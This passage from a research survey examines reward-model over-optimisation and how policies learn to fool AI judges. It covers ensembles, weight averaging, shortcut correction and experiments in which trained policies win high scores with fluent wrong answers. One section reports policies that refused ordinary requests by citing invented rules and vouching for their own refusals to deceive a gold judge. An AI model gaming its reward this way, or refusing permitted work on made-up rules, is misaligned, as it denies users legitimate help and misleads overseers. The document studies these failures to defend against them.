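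In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation became milder from round to round, and training on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training on only the latest ones. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

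### How far can a synthetic gold standard be trusted?

The gold model in these experiments is also an imperfect reward model. In the riddle example, Gao and colleagues' proxy chose an answer about a pothole from 30,000 samples. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge. Most people would surely disagree with that ranking, but the change counts as an improvement in the experiment.

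Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But gold and proxy models often come from the same model family; Gao and colleagues, for example, built both from GPT-3. If the two share a mistake, the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold reward, so a synthetic experiment may understate the problem.

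Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had this problem with creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They trained smaller judges on its labels, then used those judges to train policies by choosing between pairs of new stories. The gold judge rated policies trained by judges that answered without reasoning higher in seven of eight settings, but it also answered without reasoning, which may have biased it towards them. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of those settings, it preferred the same policies in only 42 pairs. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy the gold judge preferred began with the same line, which few human readers would enjoy.

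Later work confirms the main pattern within these limits. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those curves well. A quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is weak.

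In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating after about 130 training steps, a 4-billion one after about 320, and smaller ones at around 460, near the end of the run. This suggests that larger policies exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues' earlier result pointed the other way, but they compared policies by KL divergence, not training steps. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out pairs are equally robust. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, however, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

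They also weakened the constraint that keeps a DPO policy near its starting point, and gold ratings rose. This needn't conflict with the idea of a peak, because the recorded KL divergences were all below 1 nat and these policies may not have reached their peak. But the researchers decline to draw a safe limit from the KL records, which they had smoothed and some of which came out negative.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases in best-of-n selection with an imperfect proxy reward. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer with a trustworthy gold measure can therefore find the best stopping point by searching over n alone. The developer can't find it from the proxy reward, which keeps rising in all four cases.

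Gao and colleagues caution about extrapolating from their curves. Their policies, built on GPT-3, were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expect that more capable models may one day do so, which could break the smooth trends.

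## Can a better-built reward model prevent over-optimisation?

A policy can exploit only the errors that its reward model makes, so researchers have tried to limit over-optimisation by building reward models with fewer errors, or with errors that are harder to find. Gao and colleagues showed that larger reward models and more labels help. Other researchers have combined several reward models, updated them during training, or trained them to ignore features such as response length, and some have dropped the separate reward model.

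### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Models that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings make somewhat different mistakes, so an answer that fools one may not fool the rest. The simplest combined score is the mean, but a single very high score can still pull it up. Two more cautious scores guard against this. For scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ with mean $\bar R$, they are

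$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar R - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

The worst-case score is the lowest that any model gives. The variance-penalised score starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty that grows as the models disagree, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. Here is an invented example with three models and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | True quality | Model scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
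|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Rambling | 0.3 | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Polished but wrong | 0.2 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the rambling answer above the correct one because the first model rates the rambling answer far too high. Both cautious scores correct this, but all three scores still rank the polished wrong answer first because the models give it similarly high ratings.

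Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five reward models. In one version, they reversed a random quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and saw no over-optimisation with either cautious score. The final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and about 30% higher when they were clean. The plain mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

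Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious scores reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited the policy's improvement. Coste and colleagues also found that, during training on noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding answers that some of the models overrated.

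This experiment suited ensembles well because the five models differed only in their random seeds, and the errors the researchers added were also random. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, used human preference labels instead and reached a less favourable conclusion.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, so an ensemble of them, like those Coste and colleagues used, combines scores that are less independent.

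With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward fell in many runs with single models and shared-pretraining ensembles, but rarely with separately pretrained ensembles. However, the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM 2 compare the answers instead, they found more over-optimisation.

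They also found faults that no ensemble prevented. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and avoided numerical errors by leaving out numbers. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble gave the changed outputs higher scores.

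Lists were equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labels don't obviously explain why the reward models favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ usefully on borderline answers, but that far from the training data the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. AI feedback adds another source of shared error, because every reward model learns from the same labeller. Five reward models trained on the GPT-3.5 labels in the Tencent study would probably all have rewarded detail over correctness.

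### How many opinions are in a panel?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit in terms of correlation. Suppose that each of $J$ judges or reward models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The error of their mean score then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \text{where} \quad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

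$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges that would perform as well as the judges used. With $\rho = 0.5$, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise $J_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\rho = 2$.

In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were only as informative as about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, so an unlimited supply of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random errors in such a judge look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel.

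They also prove a limit on how much damage selection can do. If the judges' errors are normally distributed and the panel's mean error has variance $v$, choosing the highest-scoring of $K$ answers loses, on average, at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

in quality compared with choosing the best one. An unlimited panel worth 1.8 judges would have the same limit at about 150 samples as a single judge has at 16. This is a worst case and actual losses may be much smaller, but it shows that adding similar judges allows only a modest amount of extra search.

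The variance penalty cannot correct an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores look the same as they would for an answer that is two points better. Developers cannot distinguish the two cases from the scores alone, so they need an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or known answers.

Afrin and Shihab ran a small test on 120 school mathematics problems with known answers, in which panels of judges chose among 32 candidate answers to each problem. The mean score of five judges picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct candidate. Panels of five did 2.8 percentage points better than single judges on average. Worst-case and variance-penalised scores did not reliably beat the plain mean, and Eisenstein and colleagues had also found only small differences between ways of combining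 scores. But the model that wrote the candidate answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble may not help developers save human labels either. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used this disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label, and did no better than by choosing at random.

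### Averaging the models themselves

Ensembles are expensive to use, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out, because they need extra memory and computation. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative in 2024, called WARM (weight averaged reward models). It averages the parameters of $M$ fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores:

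$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m$$

Averaging the reward models' parameters produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. However, averaging generally works only for models that started from the same pretrained model, which rules out the more diverse ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. A single model also gives only one score, so training can no longer penalise disagreement between reward models.

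Later evidence for WARM is modest. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) compared it with ordinary reward models built on four base models and found that it raised accuracy, averaged over six preference datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. This was probably a weak version of WARM, because Xue averaged three snapshots of a single training run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes the method as averaging models trained under different conditions, which should make their errors less alike.

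Xue's own method made a larger difference. It starts each input with an instruction describing what the reward model should assess, followed by the prompt and answer. It then averages the scores over six wordings of the instruction and over 12 passes through the output layer, with random parts of the layer switched off each time. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, the instruction alone raised accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%, and the averaging added another 2.5 points. WARM did almost as well when Xue gave it the same instructions, so most of the gain came from explaining the task.

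Xue also trained a policy with each reward model, using a very small KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then fell with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising to the end of the run with the new one. The gold model belonged to the same Qwen 2.5 family as the proxies, so it might have missed errors common to the family. Scoring with six instructions also takes six times as much compute.

### Updating the reward model during training

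An ensemble or an averaged model still becomes out of date as the policy changes. Labelling some of the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them addresses this directly, and it made over-optimisation milder in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. If people replaced their gold model as the labeller, the 4,000 comparisons would cost $5,200 at $1.30 each, and a large project would need many more. An AI labeller would cost much less but would repeat its own consistent errors in every round.

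Researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese universities try to avoid new labels in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Their reward model receives the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states (its internal activations for that text). A small added module extracts useful information from the hidden states, and its influence grows during training. The hidden states are meant to show how the policy is changing, even when the text alone doesn't.

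After each policy update, the method treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected. It then trains only the added module and the reward model's output layer on these pairs. Another loss term spreads out the scores when the answers to a prompt have become too similar to rank clearly.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 28.4%. The new method reached 34.5%, with shorter answers than ordinary training produced. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the result to 25.4%, so the states carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

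These are large gains for a method that collects no new labels, but the labels it generates come from the reward model's own ranking. If the reward model overrates a polished wrong answer, that answer becomes the preferred one in the next pair, and training reinforces the mistake. The accuracy test wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels and may also overrate polished answers. Huang and colleagues also report, based on the results of the finished policies, that their policies moved further from the starting model without over-optimising. Their training curves show the proxy reward, which would keep rising whether or not the policies were over-optimising.

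### Removing known shortcuts

If developers know which superficial features a reward model favours, they can train it to ignore them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several features at once. Simple rules measure an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, from 0 to 10. For each pair, the loss is roughly

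$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. $K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. Pairs with similar features therefore demand a wider gap, so the reward model learns more from choices that length or flattery can't explain. The second term penalises any correlation, across a batch of answers, between the reward $r$ and the value $\Phi_j$ of each feature.

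The features have to be chosen carefully because GPT-4o's ratings also covered creativity and helpfulness, which people often want. A reward model that ignored helpfulness would be useless, so the penalty has to be weak enough for such qualities to still affect the reward.

The method largely removed reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy, but improved accuracy less. Its reward model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 87.0 for the best rival and 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B. On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, it was right 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Five of the 12 rival models did better there, and the best reached 53.0%.

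Ye and colleagues report that policies trained or selected with their reward model also won more comparisons. But they used only DPO and best-of-n with eight samples. Sampling eight responses allows at most 1.2 nats of KL divergence, compared with 8.4 nats in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, so these results provide little evidence about heavy optimisation.

Correcting for a list of features also leaves other features open to exploitation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, for example, a reward model corrected for length might still have favoured lists. Correcting for several features at once leaves fewer that are easy to exploit, but someone still has to think of each feature in advance.

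### Doing without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still use a reward, in a form that the policy itself computes:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training widens the gap in this reward between the preferred and the rejected answer. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The gap has grown from 0 to $\beta\log 5$, so the loss has fallen. But 14% of the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those answers are good.

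In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found over-optimisation with DPO and with two variants that use different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. It appeared in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and they lacked the computing power to test larger ones. Raychev and colleagues later got gains by loosening DPO's constraint, but the model had moved too little from its starting point for those gains to contradict this finding.

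### Which errors each defence can correct

Reward-model errors can be random, shared by all the models or labels involved, or caused by the policy moving away from the training data. An error can be of more than one kind, as the preference for lists was.

| Defence | Random errors | Shared errors | Errors as the policy moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Average out | Remain | Fall where the models disagree |
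| Weight averaging (WARM) | Partly average out | Remain | May fall, with little later evidence |
| Retraining on new AI labels | Fall | Remain if the labeller is wrong | Fall |
| Retraining on new human labels | Fall | Fall where people judge correctly | Fall |
| Using the policy's hidden states | Unclear | Can grow stronger | May fall, but not tested directly |
| Shortcut correction | Remain | Fall for the listed features | Fall for the listed features |
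| Direct preference methods | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Coste and colleagues' success with an ensemble and a small KL penalty suggests that developers should combine these defences. But only new human labels can correct a shared error that nobody has anticipated, and AI feedback is meant to reduce the need for those labels. The other defences can make each human label more useful by removing random errors and known shortcuts first, so that people can look for the mistakes that all the models make.

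## What happens when a model is trained directly against an AI judge?

A reward model trained on a policy's early answers goes out of date as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues proposed the direct judge to avoid this problem, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes for reasoning tasks. The direct judge isn't trained on those early answers, so it can't go out of date in this way.

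The other argument for a judge is that it can reason through an unfamiliar answer before scoring it, whereas an ordinary reward model turns an answer straight into a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) proposes using such a "thinking" language model as the reward for many types of task, and trains both the judge and the policy with reinforcement learning.

Neither argument guarantees that the judge is right. A policy can learn to write more of the answers that the judge wrongly accepts, even if the judge's accuracy on any given answer doesn't change during training.

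### Training against a frozen judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Wang first trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to imitate 2,000 worked solutions, after which they solved 33% and 61% of the held-out problems. Wang then trained these policies against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy–judge pairs.

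Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the final answer was right without writing any reasoning. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". The judges stayed frozen while the policies trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty. Wang repeated the training two to four times for each pair of judge and policy.

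To measure exploitation, Wang first set a passing score for each pair, at the level where the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Weak judges pass many wrong answers from the start, so Wang subtracted the starting rate $\text{FPR}_0$ and defined the fooled fraction as

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

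It is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than at the start and 1 if it passes every wrong answer. With the 0.5-billion policy and the 3-billion Qwen2.5 judge, the FPR rose from 26.5% to about 86%:

$$h = \frac{0.86 - 0.265}{1 - 0.265} \approx 0.81$$

Training had therefore taken the judge about four fifths of the way from its original error rate to accepting everything.

The table gives all 12 pairs. Wang measured each judge's skill before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The final fooled fraction is the average over steps 101 to 150.

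| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Steps until $h$ reached 0.3 | Final $h$ | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
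| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |

Wang logged how often the judge accepted held-out answers for 11 of the pairs, and acceptance rose in all of them. But no pair's average accuracy rose by more than 0.04 at any point in training, and under most of the weaker judges accuracy fell a long way. Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they got worse, but Wang found no clear improvement before the decline.

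The policies may have failed to improve partly because the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach them anything, so Wang ran it again with true correctness as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe worked for that policy and the judges' rewards caused its lack of progress. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge. Its collapse under the weak judges is stronger evidence against them, because with true rewards its accuracy ended about where it started.

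A developer watching only the training run could have missed all this. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the answers sampled during training became more accurate at first, in one case rising from 23% to 47% correct. But the policy chooses its tokens partly at random during training, while the held-out test took the most probable token each time. When Wang examined four of the pairs after 50 steps, the random samples had mostly become more like the policy's most probable answer, which was right about as often as before. The same happened early in training with true rewards. Making the sampling less random should give much of this gain without training.

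The answers that fooled the judges were fluent but wrong. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge still scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 such answers, 127 had their first error in the plan, such as a missing step, and 54 in the arithmetic. In nearly every pair, they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected, so the policies weren't fooling the judges by writing longer answers.

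An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking the figures and reading all the sampled answers. The program that marked answers right or wrong made some mistakes. In a sample of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, 5.7% were actually right. Correcting these mistakes lowers one final fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37 and barely changes the others.

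### How much can a judge overpay?

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern when a model judged itself. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct solutions, and was trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the correct solutions to choose the preferred answers, the model's acceptance rate did not diverge from its accuracy.

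Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This was deliberate, since the possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

A judge can overrate a policy that is right 20% of the time by at most 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. When the model could reason normally, it was right about 84% of the time, so the gap could be at most about 16 points, and Zhou measured 9. An experiment on easy problems can therefore make a judge look safe simply because the policy gives few wrong answers that the judge could mark as right.

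Judges that had played no part in training also accepted many of the wrong answers. After the first round, a Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. When Zhou required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. Shared errors like these also limit ensembles of reward models.

Judges also make many such errors outside mathematics. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking 450 human-labelled runs from *Gaia2*, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. A language model judge on its own had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. Together with its other scores, this implies that it accepted about a third of all failed runs. A system that checked the agent's actions exactly where it could, and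 used a language model only for flexible items such as the wording of a message, had a precision of 0.99. Nobody had trained the agents against either checker, but a policy trained against a judge with this many errors would have many to find.

### Judge skill or the lead over the policy?

In Wang's results, stronger judges were generally fooled less by the end of training, and within each model family the larger judge always had the lower final fooled fraction. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that a judge's resistance depends on how much more capable it is than the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) takes this view and links exploitation to judges that are weaker than the policy. The other explanation is that resistance depends on the judge's own skill, regardless of the policy's.

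If a judge's reliability depends on its lead over the policy, developers will need ever stronger judges as policies improve. If it depends instead on the judge's own skill, a good judge can remain useful with stronger policies.

Simply replacing a judge with a weaker one can't decide between the two accounts, because this lowers its skill and its lead together. Wang therefore looked for pairs in which they pointed in opposite directions. The lead is

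$$g = \operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the 3-billion Qwen2.5 judge with the smaller policy, the lead $g$ is $1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40$. The 7-billion judge is more skilled, but its lead over the larger policy is only about 1.5. The 3-billion judge's fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7-billion judge, and finished about twice as high. If the lead determined how quickly a judge is fooled, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long. A second comparison that Wang had also chosen in advance gave the same result.

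These two comparisons suggest that the judge's own skill matters more than the lead, but the evidence from all 12 pairs is less clear. The final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the lead, so AUC looks like the better predictor, but the 95% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Neither AUC nor the lead was clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation.

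For any one policy, the second term of $g$ is constant, so AUC and the lead rank its judges in the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the two measures, and these all depend on a single difference in accuracy, 33% versus 61%. Adding policies with a wider range of skill would therefore help more than testing more judges. The 12 pairs also aren't independent, since they share judges and policies.

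A more direct test keeps the judge fixed and changes the policy. If the lead matters, the larger policy should fool the same judge sooner. With three of the four judges used to train both policies, the larger policy took longer than the smaller one to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3. With the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it took slightly less time to reach 0.3, and it reached 0.5 after about 90 steps instead of 190. Wang gives the 0.5 result little weight because that threshold is just above the level at which exploitation of that judge settled, so small fluctuations determine when a run crosses it.

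The experiment also barely tests judges weaker than the policy, which is the case the lead account is mainly about. Only Qwen3 0.6B was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as the policy's 61%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge lasted about as long against the same policy, which is no evidence that the lead matters. But AUC didn't predict how long Qwen3 0.6B would last very well either, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC and took nearly twice as long to fool.

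Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges train better policies, even when the judge is already larger than the policy, which fits both accounts. A developer can at least conclude that parameter count is a poor guide to a judge's skill across model families, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Wang's experiment finished with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Wang also tried to predict the outcome before training, screening eight candidate measures and testing the best one on three new judges. This measure is roughly how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's score. It got one comparison between the new judges wrong, while AUC ranked all three correctly. With only three judges, though, a random ordering would be right one time in six.

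### Does reasoning protect the judge?

Wang's judges answered in a single token, so the experiment tested whether avoiding staleness is enough. It did not test judges that think first.

One of Zhou's tests suggests that telling a judge to think can fail if it has already read the answer. A judge told to recompute the solution while it could see the policy's answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. In the first case, the judge's solution had evidently followed the one it was checking. When the second procedure was used as the training reward, the judge stopped accepting wrong answers.

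This is a large improvement, but it depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. A judge that accepts only exact matches with its own answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy got wrong, so its answers were close to an answer key. The method has no obvious equivalent for open-ended writing, because two good essays on the same subject don't match.

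Liu and colleagues tested reasoning judges on requests that have no answer key. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores, some directly and some after reasoning. The reasoning judges were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained three policies against these judges and had the gold judge rate the results.

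| Judge | Agreement with gold judge on a fixed test | Policies' gold scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

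On the fixed test, the two kinds of 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge differed by less than one point, and the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did better than both. Training against them gave opposite results. Almost every policy eventually neared the maximum score from the judge it trained with, but the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained with the first three judges and rose for those trained with the last two.

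Among judges without reasoning, larger ones led to a higher peak in gold scores and a later fall, as larger reward models do, but none prevented the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none of them prevented it. Rubrics from the gold judge raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement to 89.7, the highest of all, but didn't change the outcome. Reasoning alone wasn't a defence either. Policies exploited a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge less severely than its counterpart without reasoning, but their gold scores still declined. Policies trained against the off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter model, which reasoned but had no special training, improved only a little.

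With a small judge that imitates a strong judge's reasoning, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had earned these scores largely by deceiving the gold judge. The policies refused ordinary requests by citing invented rules and vouched for their own refusals. The Llama 3.1 8B policy did this in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

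### When the gold judge is fooled too

Researchers usually test for over-optimisation by checking whether a stronger model's scores fall while the proxy's rise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, both scores rose while the answers became useless, so this test would not have detected the problem.

The two judges shared mistakes because one had learned to imitate the other. Gold and proxy models from the same family can also share mistakes. As the imitation improves, the policy finds fewer ways to raise the proxy's score without also raising the gold judge's, so the two scores stay closer together. If the imitation were perfect, the experiment could never detect over-optimisation, however bad the answers became. The weaker judges in the table may have looked worse partly because their policies exploited mistakes that the gold judge didn't share.

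So a falling gold score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one is weak evidence that answers have improved. The same caution applies to earlier reports that a defence "stopped" over-optimisation, as measured by a synthetic gold model. Researchers who rely on such a model need to read the answers or have people rate them. Wang and Zhou avoided the problem by using known answers, so persuasive writing couldn't affect the score, but this works only for tasks that have known answers.

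The Llama policy also got inflated scores from a different judge. Liu and colleagues entered it in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline's instead of scoring them individually. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), a far more capable model, but only 39.1% on a set of difficult practical requests. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the practical requests, close to OpenAI's o3 model on both.

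This degree of success may depend on the starting model, since the policies built on the Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard. The judges also date from 2025, and newer ones might detect these particular tricks. The gold judge was fooled even though its prompt already instructed it to give very poor marks to answers designed to win a high score, and the researchers reworded the prompt several times without success.

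### Can calibrated scores make a judge safer?

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose calibrating the judge instead. They argue that judges mislead a policy partly because they are overconfident. A calibrated judge's scores match how often answers with those scores are correct, so they could reflect uncertainty and would mean the same thing on every prompt.

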